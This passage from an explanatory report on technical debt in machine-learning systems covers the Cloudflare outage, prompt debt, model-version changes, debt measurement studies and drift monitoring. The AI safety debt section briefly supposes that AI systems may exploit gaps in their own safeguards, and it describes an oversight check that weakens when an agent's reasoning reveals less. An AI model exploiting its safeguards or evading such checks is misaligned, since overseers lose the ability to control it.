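| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

By this timeline, the worst of the outage lasted about three hours, although InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) gives two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

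The permissions change was sensible, but it triggered the outage by exposing two existing weaknesses. The query relied on an old assumption that it would only return columns from "default", and the proxy had no safe way to reject a bad file. Naming the database in the query would have prevented the outage, as would a proxy that kept using the previous file. Reversing the permissions change would have fixed the symptoms but left both weaknesses in place.

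Cloudflare didn't describe the outage as technical debt, but it fits several of the mechanisms above. The query was in effect an undeclared consumer of the database's list of columns, and the feature file was an unstable dependency of the proxy. The model itself did not cause the outage, so in the accounting identity given at the start, all the harm belongs in the last bracket, the difference between the designed model and the running system.

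InfoQ reports that a second outage, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for around 25 minutes. Like the first, it followed an almost instant worldwide configuration change. In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare traced both outages to code written as if its inputs would always be valid. The company now releases most configuration changes gradually, and its systems fall back on the last good file. If there is none, some products, including Bot Management, let traffic through with reduced functions, while others block it, depending on which Cloudflare judged better. New coding rules, enforced by AI reviewers, forbid the construct that crashed the proxy.

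Cloudflare says that these rules would have stopped both outages before the code was released. They probably would have stopped the crash, but a rule against crashing wouldn't have helped in the old proxy, which didn't crash. In an ordinary code review, reviewers would have had little reason to look at the query, which was valid and unedited. Checking the file and releasing it gradually would have helped with both proxies. However, gradual release also means that a new defence takes longer to reach the whole network while bots are already using a new tactic.

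### Prompts, model versions and default settings

A company that builds on another company's language model may never train anything itself, but it still has a configuration. This includes the prompt (the instructions the model receives with each request), the model version, the descriptions of any tools the model can use, and the settings. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts that have no owner, tests or documentation, and for phrases in them whose purpose nobody remembers. One of its examples is xAI's chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, a single unreviewed change to Grok's prompt put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring review of any changes.

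Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought back deprecated instructions. One of them told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists. The update was live for 16 hours. By this account, the deprecated instructions were dead code written in English. Reviewing edits to the prompt might not have caught the problem, because the change was in a program that helped assemble the instructions.

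The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and blames Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. Both explanations could be true, since old instructions may have set off the episode and Grok's training and xAI's aims may have affected how badly it responded. xAI said it identified the harmful lines by experiment, but outsiders know too little about Grok's training to judge how much each cause contributed.

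The model is itself an unstable dependency. *Backward compatibility*, a copy of part of OpenAI's technical reference, says that the same prompt may work differently across dated versions of a model, and that OpenAI doesn't count this as a breaking change. It advises companies to specify an exact version and run their own tests. Some model names are meant to switch to newer models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* says "chat-latest" points to the latest quick-response model used in ChatGPT, and recommends a different model for production. An exact version, like any frozen copy, goes out of date. The tests can also depend on an outside supplier. OpenAI's *Working with evals* says the company scheduled its own evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there needed somewhere else to run them.

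Default settings cause trouble because they don't appear anywhere in a company's code. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a change to the default for how much a model reasons before it answers. Leaving the setting out commonly meant no reasoning with GPT-5.4, but it means a medium amount with GPT-5.6. A developer who changes only the model's name may therefore get slower and more expensive answers. In one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, requests that use tools are also incompatible with the new default. The guide warns against "a blind model-string replacement" and lists other things to check, from tool descriptions to price tables. Specifying the setting explicitly helps only until a later model stops supporting the chosen value. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra doesn't support the no-reasoning setting, so a company that had specified it has to change its code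 again.

Old prompts can also behave like correction cascades. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, they often describe a task in too much detail because earlier models needed the help, and the extra detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* therefore recommends starting again with the smallest prompt that still works. This is risky if nobody recorded why each instruction is there. "Keep the answer to three steps" may have compensated for a weak model, while "never promise a refund" may be there because of a lawsuit. The later GPT-5.6 guide advises against rewriting a working set of prompts wholesale and instead recommends small edits in response to measured failures, which seems safer for a company with poor records.

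A better model can expose an existing fault. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it reads while it works, and strongly recommends auditing them. If two files give conflicting instructions, an older model might have ignored one, but Astra may stop and ask for clarification.

Tool descriptions also affect what a model does. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) argues that they work as instructions, so an ambiguous name or a missing argument type can lead a model to call the wrong tool or invent a result. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) studied descriptions written for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and found that repeated tool names and wrong explanations of parameters were widespread. When several suppliers offered equivalent tools, those whose descriptions met the study's standard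 had a 72% chance of being chosen, against a baseline of 20%. The experiment measured which tool the model chose, not whether it finished the task. Even so, someone who tidies a description may change how the product behaves without realising it.

Dingler thinks most prompt debt goes unnoticed because companies underinvest in tests, and attributes this to the cost of testing. Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat, but every test of a prompt requires paid calls to a model. Suppose the ticket company has 500 test cases, runs each five times because the answers vary, and uses a chain of four calls per answer. Testing even a one-word change then takes 10,000 calls, which cost $100 at an assumed one cent per call. Developers do notice some of the debt. *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) gives the example of a code comment that reads "TODO: Make max_tokens configurable". Dingler's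 claim that most of the debt goes unnoticed is plausible but hard to test, because undiscovered debt can't be counted.

### Objections to the metaphor

Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric that a team could track over time. They add that a team's speed isn't evidence of low debt, because the debt's full effects appear only later and teams often get into debt by moving fast.

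Fowler's two days of interest are an estimate, because nobody built the feature in the clean version of the code to check that it would take four days. Interest on technical debt is also less predictable than interest on a loan. Cloudflare's query caused no harm while the permissions stayed the same, then did a great deal of damage in one day after they changed. To value that debt in October 2025, an engineer would have needed to know about a change that another team was planning.

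The other objection is that people can call almost any fault "debt". The textbook chapter *Technical Debt* includes data, infrastructure, versioning and requirements debt, and says that using machine learning where simple rules would do also creates debt. Sculley and colleagues' own list includes team culture and changes in the outside world. If a shift in customers' behaviour counts as debt, the term no longer separates technical debt from data mismatch.

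The chapter also quotes a narrower definition from a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, which limits technical debt to ways of building software that are convenient in the short term but "can make a future change more costly or impossible". By this definition, a fault is debt only if the system had a feature before the trigger that made a later change harder. The severity script and Cloudflare's query meet this condition, but an engineer's typing error in new code doesn't, nor does a competitor's new product that makes customers less patient.

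Hindsight remains a problem even with the narrower definition. After an outage, any missing check looks like a shortcut, although engineers can't check everything and may have been right to spend their time on other risks. Calling the omission technical debt is more convincing if someone identified the weakness before it caused harm.

### When debt is worth taking on

Sculley and colleagues say plainly that not all debt is bad, and Cunningham thought it was a good idea to release software early in order to learn from it. A rough calculation can help with the decision. Let $B$ be the days of work that a shortcut saves now, and $V$ the value of releasing earlier, also in days of work. Let $i$ be the expected interest per month, $m$ the number of months until the team decides whether to keep the system, $q$ the chance that it does, and $R$ the days needed to repair the shortcut at that point.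 The shortcut is the cheaper choice if

$$m\,i+q\,R<B+V.$$

Suppose the severity script saves 10 days. It slows the team by one day a month and has a 5% monthly chance of causing a fault that takes 20 days to deal with, so the expected loss is $i=1+0.05\times 20=2$ days a month. After three months, the team will decide whether to keep the system. If it does, properly replacing the script will take 12 days. If an early release has no value in itself, the script is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping the system is below one in three. If an early release is worth five days, that limit rises to 75%.

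All of these numbers are estimates, and $i$ is usually the least certain. The formula assumes that the debt doesn't grow, but in the ticket example two other programs came to rely on the script's output, which would have raised both $i$ and $R$. It also counts only the company's own costs, not the harm to customers whose urgent tickets went to the bottom of the pile. The textbook chapter distinguishes prudent debt, which is a good investment, from reckless debt, whose later costs can ruin a project. In its example, a company that makes delivery robots might sensibly copy models onto its first robots by hand instead of automating the process, but it would be reckless to skip safety tests, because an accident could lead to lawsuits and the loss of the company's licences.

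Some debts are also much harder to repay than others. The same chapter notes that a team can add monitoring to a finished product, but a company that has already ordered thousands of robots can't easily add the spare sensors that a risk analysis would have shown to be necessary. If a team takes on debt deliberately, the chapter recommends recording it in the team's task list, making one person responsible for it and setting a goal for when to repay it. A team may also be able to remove most of the risk without repaying the whole debt. For example, it would have taken a few minutes to make the severity script raise an alarm whenever it encountered an option it didn't recognise.

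## What has been measured about technical debt

To replace the guesses in the severity-script calculation with measurements, a company would need evidence of how much debt systems have, whether it grows and how much harm it does. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Ximenes, 2025) gave nine experienced professionals a list of 34 possible sources of debt, and they kept 30 and considered 24 highly relevant. Professionals know what slows them down, but nine people's opinions can't show how common a problem is or how much harm it does. Researchers have therefore turned to counts, mainly of the safeguards a team has and the shortcuts its developers admit to.

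### The ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) is a checklist of 28 tests from Google, with seven in each of four groups. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented results, or a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The table scores the ticket company, with invented practices:

| Group | What the seven tests cover | What the company does | Points |
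|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Schema, usefulness of features, cost of features, rules on permitted data, privacy, speed of adding features, tests of feature code | Automatic schema and privacy checks; a manual check that each feature helps | 2.5 |
| Model | Code review, link between offline and online results, tuning, effect of the model's age, comparison with a simpler model, quality for important groups, fairness | Automatic review rules and tuning; manual comparisons with a simpler model and between languages | 3 |
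| Infrastructure | Repeatable training, tests of model code, tests of the whole pipeline, quality check before release, debugging of single predictions, gradual release, return to an earlier model | Automatic quality checks, gradual release and return to an earlier model; manual debugging | 3.5 |
| Monitoring | Notice of changes in dependencies, data checks, training-serving skew, model's age, invalid numbers, speed and memory, prediction quality | Automatic alerts about speed; a manual check of accuracy when labels arrive | 1.5 |

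The final score is the lowest of the four totals, so the company gets 1.5. Breck and colleagues describe a score between 1 and 2 as a first pass that may need more investment. The average of the four totals is 2.6, which would have put the company in the next band, "reasonably tested". A score above 3 is suitable for critical systems, and one above 5 is exceptional.

Breck and colleagues use the lowest total because they consider all four groups important, and this stops a team from making up for poor monitoring with extra work on the model. But if engineers wrote automatic tests for all the feature code, including the severity script, the data group would rise to 3.5 and the company's score would stay at 1.5. An automatic notice whenever another team changed the ticket form would raise the company's score to 2.5. Under this rule, only a test in the weakest group can raise the score, and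 no single test can if two groups tie for the lowest total, although Breck and colleagues write that adding any test will raise it.

"The ML Test Score" reports interviews with 36 Google teams. It gives the teams' average score on each test but no team's total, so it doesn't show how many were "reasonably tested". No test was used by more than 80% of the teams, though at least half the teams had some credit for most tests. Many teams released models gradually, often because their tools made it easy. Few tested the whole pipeline, and the check for training-serving skew was among the least used, although skew had caused production problems for many teams. One team found that a thousand-line file that created its features had no tests. Several teams relied on a larger team upstream to notice faults in their data.

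These interviews show that the checklist finds gaps even at a company with a strong testing culture, but not that a low score leads to harm. Breck and colleagues calibrated the bands against some of Google's own systems and say the results broadly matched other impressions of them, but they don't compare scores with later failures or repair times. The score also measures protection against debt more than debt itself, so a small, simple system might score low but be easy to maintain, while a well-monitored pipeline jungle might take weeks to change.

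### Shortcuts that developers admit to

Programmers often leave comments in their code admitting that something is unfinished or makeshift, such as "TODO make this code simpler". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. It is easy to study because software can search millions of public comments and record when each was added and removed.

*23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (OBrien, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) searched the histories of 2,641 popular machine-learning projects written in Python and found 68,820 comments that seemed to admit debt. The researchers labelled 856 of these by hand, using 23 types specific to machine learning. Of the debts that fitted one of these types, 31% concerned data, 23% dependence on other code, and 17% came from gaps in knowledge, such as "TODO figure out what exactly size does". The large share for data fits Sculley and colleagues' account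 of where problems arise in machine-learning systems.

However, many of these comments describe something milder than a harmful shortcut. OBrien and colleagues also sorted the sample by ordinary software categories. Of the debts they could classify, 41% were unmet requirements, such as missing features or slow code, and another 10% were known bugs. The narrower Dagstuhl definition counts a shortcut as debt only if it makes later changes harder, so a missing feature may not qualify.

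Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 others, all in Python. In repeated random samples, developers admitted debt in a median of 1.9% of comments in the machine-learning projects and 0.9% in the others. Among all the comments, the shares were 3.5% and 2%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because random samples should come close to the overall share, but both sets show a higher rate in machine-learning projects. Developers also rewrote machine-learning code much more, which the researchers think may explain the difference, though they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

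Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated the comparison with a third group, projects that use or support large language models. Each group had 159 projects:

| | Language-model projects | Other machine-learning projects | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of current comments admitting debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time from a project's start to its first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
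| Median time an admission lasts | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share of admissions that developers removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

Selvanayagam and colleagues found that machine-learning projects had only 1.27 times the rate of technical debt found in other software, compared with Bhatia and colleagues' headline figure of 2.1. They suggest that better tools and practices have narrowed the gap. That may be true, but the two studies used different samples, and Bhatia and colleagues' ratio for all comments was only 1.75.

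The study also describes debts that come from relying on other companies' fast-changing software. For example, one developer wrote "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3", referring to the program that splits text into pieces for the model. It is unclear how common such debts are, because the paper gives the share of its three new types as 22.4% in most places but 15% in another. Selvanayagam and colleagues report that Aljohani and Do found prompts to be a main source of debt in language-model projects. The two studies may disagree because they looked at different software. Of the 159 language-model projects, 101 were tools or infrastructure, which helps explain why 23% of the debt assigned to a stage of development came from pretraining. Few companies with a support chatbot do any pretraining.

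### How far to trust the admissions

Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of the comments that the software had flagged as admitting debt in language-model projects, and 44% didn't admit any. If that rate holds throughout, the true share in those projects is about 2.2%, not 3.95%. They didn't make the same check for ordinary software. If fewer than 31% of its comments were flagged by mistake, ordinary software would have more admitted debt than language-model projects, which would reverse the order in the table.

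The timings are also uncertain. The language-model projects began after November 2022, so their developers had less time to remove anything. The reported median time from a file's creation to its first admission in these projects is 1,144 days, which is longer than the whole period from November 2022 to the end of data collection in early November 2025. *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* cites earlier research on ordinary software in which admissions lasted 18 to 172 days, compared with the median of 776 days in the table. Differences this large probably come partly from the choice of projects and the way researchers match each comment to its removal.

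Selvanayagam and colleagues found that developers removed only 4.2% of the first admissions in language-model files, compared with about half of all admissions. They conclude that early shortcuts become nearly permanent and recommend stricter review of new files. Such reviews may well be worthwhile, but the counts are hard to reconcile. They imply that about 36,800 first admissions were never removed, while the study found only 19,875 admissions of any kind in the current code. The larger number may include duplicates, or comments in files that developers later deleted, where the shortcuts no longer cause problems.

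By January 2021, developers had removed about 27% of the comments that OBrien and colleagues found. Even an accurate count of deleted comments wouldn't measure repayment, because a developer can delete a comment without fixing the problem, or fix the problem and leave the comment. The researchers also tried to estimate the effort of repayment from how much code changed when a comment was removed. Developers removed comments admitting to poorly separated parts of a program sooner than most, but changed more code when they did. The size of an edit comes closer to measuring effort than a count of comments does, although one edit may include a lot of unrelated work.

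Some evidence on interest comes from ordinary software. *Identifying Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Tracking Systems using Machine Learning* (2022) cites a finding that 42% to 44% of admitted debt carried positive interest, meaning it took more effort to repay over time. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) cites a figure of 8.1% to 13.8% for debt that came to need less effort. If both figures apply to similar code, a large share of admitted debt becomes neither harder nor easier to repay, and a team that repaid all of it would waste some of its time.

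The biggest weakness of counting admissions is that it makes honest developers look worse. If the writer of the severity script had added "TODO: handle unknown options", the company's measured debt would have gone up, but its risk would probably have gone down, because the next engineer would have had a warning. Undiscovered debts, such as an undeclared consumer of the ticket scores, don't appear in the count. Many admissions also appear outside the code, including in issue trackers, where teams record bugs and planned work. *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) cites research that could trace only 29% of the debts admitted in issue trackers to the source code.

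These studies are good evidence that developers knowingly leave shortcuts in machine-learning systems and that many remain for a year or more. They are weak evidence about which kind of software has the most debt, and they don't connect the comments to outages or bad predictions.

### Code written by AI

The studies above group projects by what the software does, not by who wrote it, so they don't show whether AI-written code adds to debt. Two results mentioned earlier offer indirect evidence. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether maintainers would merge a change, even the best model in Anthropic's comparison scored below 50%. A company that accepted all such changes without review would probably add debt, though a human score on the same tasks would make the comparison fairer. However, AI reviewers like Cloudflare's should keep some debt out. Neither result measures how easy the code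 is to maintain a year later.

AI could make shortcuts either more or less worthwhile, even if it makes all programming faster. In the earlier calculation, the severity script saved 10 days, added two days of work a month for three months, and would take 12 days to replace. Suppose AI cuts the replacement to two days. The shortcut would then always save time, because even a company certain to keep the system would spend eight days to save 10. But the same AI might also write the proper version faster, so that the shortcut saves only two days. It would then never be worth taking, because the three months of interest alone would take six days.

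To test whether AI assistance adds technical debt, researchers could randomly assign people to complete programming tasks with or without AI, then ask other engineers to change the code months later and compare the time they take and the faults they introduce. This would be better than counting comments, because a language model may write "TODO" more or less often than a person does, whatever the quality of its code.

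### A catalogue of debts

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed published research instead of code. Their search returned 1,351 results, from which they selected 60 studies. Two researchers marked passages that described debt-like problems, grouped them under 101 labels, and merged these into 31 kinds of debt (one passage says 32). They then sorted the kinds by root cause into seven classes:

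- data and software libraries
- models and code
- algorithms
- design and architecture
- operation
- documentation and communication
- testing

A list like this can help a team notice a problem it hadn't considered, and it shows that researchers have described each kind. The review cites 27 sources for "data debt", nine for pipeline jungles and only two for the use of too many different machine-learning libraries. These counts measure researchers' attention, and a problem may appear in few papers because it is rare, dull or hard to study. The review included only studies that explicitly discussed technical debt in AI systems, so it can't test whether debt is the best description of those systems' problems.

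The number of kinds of technical debt depends largely on how finely researchers divide them. OBrien and colleagues used 23, while two other studies that Tukur and colleagues summarise used 9 and 18. The categories are also broad. Data debt includes biased data and missing values, and one of the review's examples is a bank that renames the fields in its transaction records, so that its fraud model misreads them and raises false alarms. That failure could equally be classed as a data mismatch. The example is hypothetical, so it shows how data debt could cause harm but not how often it does.

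### AI safety debt

*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) proposes extending the idea from maintenance to safety. It defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. Suppose the ticket company lets an AI agent issue refunds, and its main safeguard is an employee who reads the agent's written reasoning. If the company switches to a model whose reasoning reveals less, the safeguard gets weaker even though nobody has changed it.

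The paper claims that this debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt because AI systems' capabilities and uses change unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, the harm falls largely on third parties, and adversaries or the AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps.

Ordinary technical debt has some of these features too. Cloudflare's engineers didn't foresee their outage, and it harmed many people who had never heard of the company. Attackers also exploit ordinary security holes. The need for new science is a clearer difference, because an engineer can estimate that replacing the severity script will take 12 days, but nobody can give a similar estimate for a safety method that doesn't exist yet. A system that exploits its own safeguards is also unlike an old script, which doesn't respond to attempts to check it.

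The position paper proposes a register of "debt cards", each connecting a safety claim to the evidence for it and to the organisation's decisions. A company could easily count its open cards and record the age of their evidence, but ten minor gaps may matter less than one serious one. The definition also requires a cost, which can't be estimated reliably if the repair depends on unsolved research. People may also disagree about which safety approach a system needs, and therefore about whether a gap exists.

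Like comments in code, a register contains only the gaps that a company knows about and is willing to write down. If the register grows, the system may be becoming more dangerous, or its developers may be becoming more candid. One way to test the register's value would be to record gaps before release and check whether later incidents occur more often in the areas with recorded gaps.

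## Detecting a failure and finding which kind it is

A team can write down the gaps and shortcuts it knows about, but it still has to notice when one of them, or something nobody recorded, starts to harm customers. Measuring accuracy is the most direct way to notice, but if the ticket company scores 10,000 tickets a week and waits two weeks for labels, a fault can affect 20,000 tickets before anyone can measure the damage. Until then the company has only indirect signs, and it can't tell from most of them what went wrong.

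### What a team can see before the labels arrive

Input statistics are available immediately. The company can track how many tickets come from the phone app, how often a field is blank and how long customers have waited. A sudden change in one column also gives engineers somewhere to start looking.

Prediction statistics, such as the share of tickets the model flags, are just as quick and pick up anything that moves the scores. But changes can cancel out. If waiting times fall while customers raise the severity more often, the average score may stay the same. In banking, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn of the same problem when analysts watch only the average predicted risk of their borrowers (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

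The first labels to arrive can mislead because they aren't a random sample. Suppose 10 of every 100 tickets eventually escalate, and angry customers escalate quickly. Three days after filing, six of the 10 have escalated and 24 of the other 90 have closed. Among these 30 labelled tickets, the escalation rate is 20%, twice the true rate. The company can avoid this error by measuring the share of all tickets that escalate within three days of filing, and comparing this month's share with last month's.

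Monitoring also needs to track which period each figure describes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses two clocks, one for input statistics, which describe the present, and one for accuracy, which lags by the label delay. If a drop in accuracy appears today and labels take two weeks to arrive, the figure describes predictions made two weeks ago, so this week's software changes probably aren't the cause.

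Complaints can reflect the real goal more closely than any of these statistics, but they miss customers who tolerate problems without complaining, like the clinic that lost access to its records.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions about what teams do in practice, held with 37 people from six organisations in finance, e-commerce and industry. Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked statistics on their predictions, teams in five tracked the feature values the model received, and teams in only four tracked outcomes such as sales or customer satisfaction. Outcomes change for many reasons besides the model, and regulations or business risk prevented some teams from turning the model off for a few customers as a comparison.

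Data faults, such as stale or corrupted tables, were the main kind of failure in six sessions. Teams mostly traced the causes by hand, and only two had a diagram of how data flowed through their system. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change at the point where source data entered the system. Another took months to realise that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. One participant described colleagues as the team's monitoring tool. Teams usually recorded each version of their code and settings, but nothing automatically linked those records to the alarms.

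Seven sessions can't show how common each practice is, and the researchers relied on participants' accounts without checking their dashboards or incident records. Still, participants described similar difficulty telling whether a change mattered, even when they could easily see that a number had changed.

### The population stability index

Banks often measure a change in inputs or scores with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst sorts the values into bins and compares each bin's share of the training data, $p_j$, with its share in serving, $q_j$:

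$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (q_j-p_j)\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

Suppose half of the training tickets had waited less than a day and half had waited longer, and the split in serving is now 70% to 30%. Then

$$\text{PSI}=0.2\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}-0.2\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx 0.067+0.102\approx 0.17.$$

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) attributes the usual PSI thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. The ticket company should therefore investigate.

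These thresholds ignore sample size. If nothing has changed, chance gives an average PSI of about $(B-1)/n$, where $B$ is the number of bins and $n$ the number of new records. With 10 bins and 50 tickets, that average is 0.18, which is higher than the PSI in the example above. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with the same bin count and sample size and no change in the data, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples.

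They also object that PSI misses real changes in large samples. With 500 records and a true PSI of 0.10, the measured PSI almost never reached 0.25. This objection is less convincing, because the large sample was correctly measuring a value well below 0.25. PSI can't show whether a change of that size does any harm.

To see why, suppose the model gets 2% of short-wait tickets wrong and 20% of long-wait ones. At the original 50/50 split, its error is 11%. When short waits rise to 70% of tickets, the error falls to 7.4%. If long waits had risen to 70% instead, the error would have been 14.6%. PSI would have been 0.17 in both cases.

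### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. Many alarms go off well before the loss has risen that far. Shankar and Parameswaran trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict which passengers would leave a large tip. From February onwards, a standard test found significant differences between the training data and new rides, but accuracy didn't fall until late March. They also trained a second model to tell old rides from new ones, and it detected the change at about the time accuracy fell, which is encouraging, though this is only one episode.

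Other researchers have tried to build alarms that respond only to harmful changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a detector for models that work on tabular data, and it raised false alarms on harmless shifts in four datasets. When the detector also required a drop in the model's confidence, it correctly raised no alarm in 83% of harmless cases, up from 50%, while its detection of harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. It still raised a false alarm on a bank-marketing dataset, where the model became much less confident although the shift was harmless.

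A model's predicted probabilities can also stay high while its accuracy falls. Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from those probabilities, which works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the tickets it scores at 0.8 escalate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a concept shift damages calibration, so these estimates are typically too high just when a team needs them. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for disagreement between models, and reports few false alarms when a shift does no harm. But none of these methods can detect a pure concept shift.

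Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) demonstrated such a change in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They built a simulator from a survey of mental health among technology workers and trained a model to predict who had sought treatment. They then gradually weakened the link between treatment and reports that a condition interfered with work, without changing the inputs. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but the detectors gave no reliable warning. One detector, which monitored all 22 features, raised occasional alarms, but these were unrelated to the size of the change. The researchers chose a change that such detectors can't pick up, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

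Testing many features, like using many guardrail metrics, also produces false alarms by chance. If the company tests 40 features every day at the usual 5% significance level, it can expect two false alarms a day even if nothing changes. Dividing the 5% among the 40 tests would reduce this to a false alarm on about one day in 20.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated a month of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it raised one on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. More data therefore prevents most of PSI's false alarms. Significance tests have the opposite problem, because in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how large a change is tolerable, such as five percentage points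 in any bin, and testing whether the data have moved further than that.

A team cannot easily tell which of these methods will work on its own system. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

### Dividing a fall in performance among its causes

Once some new labels exist, a team can ask how much of the loss comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and answers. Cai and colleagues start from the fact that one can compare the old and new relations only on kinds of ticket that occur in both sets of data. They therefore construct a shared mix $S$, in which each kind of ticket $x$ has a weight proportional to

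$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are its old and new frequencies. A kind that is rare in either set gets little weight. Let $R_P(S)$ be the model's average error on the shared mix if the old relation between features and answers still held, and define the other terms similarly. Then

$$R_Q(Q)-R_P(P)=[R_P(S)-R_P(P)]+[R_Q(S)-R_P(S)]+[R_Q(Q)-R_Q(S)].$$

The first and last brackets measure the effect of changed inputs, and the middle one the effect of a changed relation. Take the company's common and rare tickets again, and suppose the model has also become worse at the common ones:

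| Kind of ticket | Old share | New share | Share in $S$ | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 60% | 82% | 2% | 5% |
| Rare | 10% | 40% | 18% | 20% | 20% |

The overall error has risen from 3.8% to 11%. On the shared mix it would be 5.27% under the old relation and 7.73% under the new one. The changed relation therefore accounts for about 2.5 points of the rise, and the changed mix for the other 4.7.

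Cai and colleagues tested the method on employment predictions in which they had deliberately created known problems. They first left education out of a model trained on West Virginia, and the method attributed much of the model's drop in performance in Maryland to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. They then trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and the method pointed to unfamiliar inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data covered all ages but included too many young people, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The diagnosis led to a remedy that worked in each case, but the method may give a less clear answer in real systems, where there may be several unknown causes. It also needs labels from both periods.

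*Why did the Model Fail?* divides the loss among any number of causes using the Shapley value. Suppose the company's error rises from 10% to 19% after both its customers and its prices change. With only the new customers it would have been 12%, and with only the new prices 13%. If the customers change first, they add two points and the prices add seven. If the prices change first, they add three and the customers add six. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is four points for the customers and five for the prices.

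The method requires a diagram of which variables affect which others, and the data must include every variable in the diagram. Data alone generally isn't enough to determine the diagram. In one of the paper's examples, the method attributes the same loss entirely to the inputs if they cause the answer, and entirely to the answer if it causes the inputs.

The researchers applied the method to a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some older patients, and tested it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to patients' ages, which mainly shows that it can find a cause the researchers had introduced. Adding more older patients from the Midwest reduced the model's error in the South by 10.8%, a better result than retraining on the 250 available Southern records or on both sets together.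 For tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss in performance to differences in the images.

None of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed used causal diagrams to explain shifts in production. A more important limit for diagnosis is that the methods accept the recorded data and labels as correct. A broken script that writes the wrong severity looks like a change in customers, and a badly chosen label doesn't show up at all.

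### A sequence of checks

Other checks can find these two problems. It makes sense to start with the cheap ones:

| Check | Result | What it suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay logged requests through the training code | Feature values differ | Training-serving skew | Correct the code or train on logged values |
| Roll back recent changes for some customers | The old version does better | The change caused or exposed the failure | Keep the old version while repairing the fault |
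| Reweight old test data to the new mix | The estimated error rises | Covariate shift | Reweight the training data, and label more of the kinds that have become common |
| Label a random sample of recent tickets | The error is higher than reweighting predicts | Concept shift, or tickets unlike any in the old data | Retrain on new labels or add a missing feature |
| Have people judge outputs against the real goal | The system scores well on its labels but fails customers | Metric gap | Change the label or the metric |

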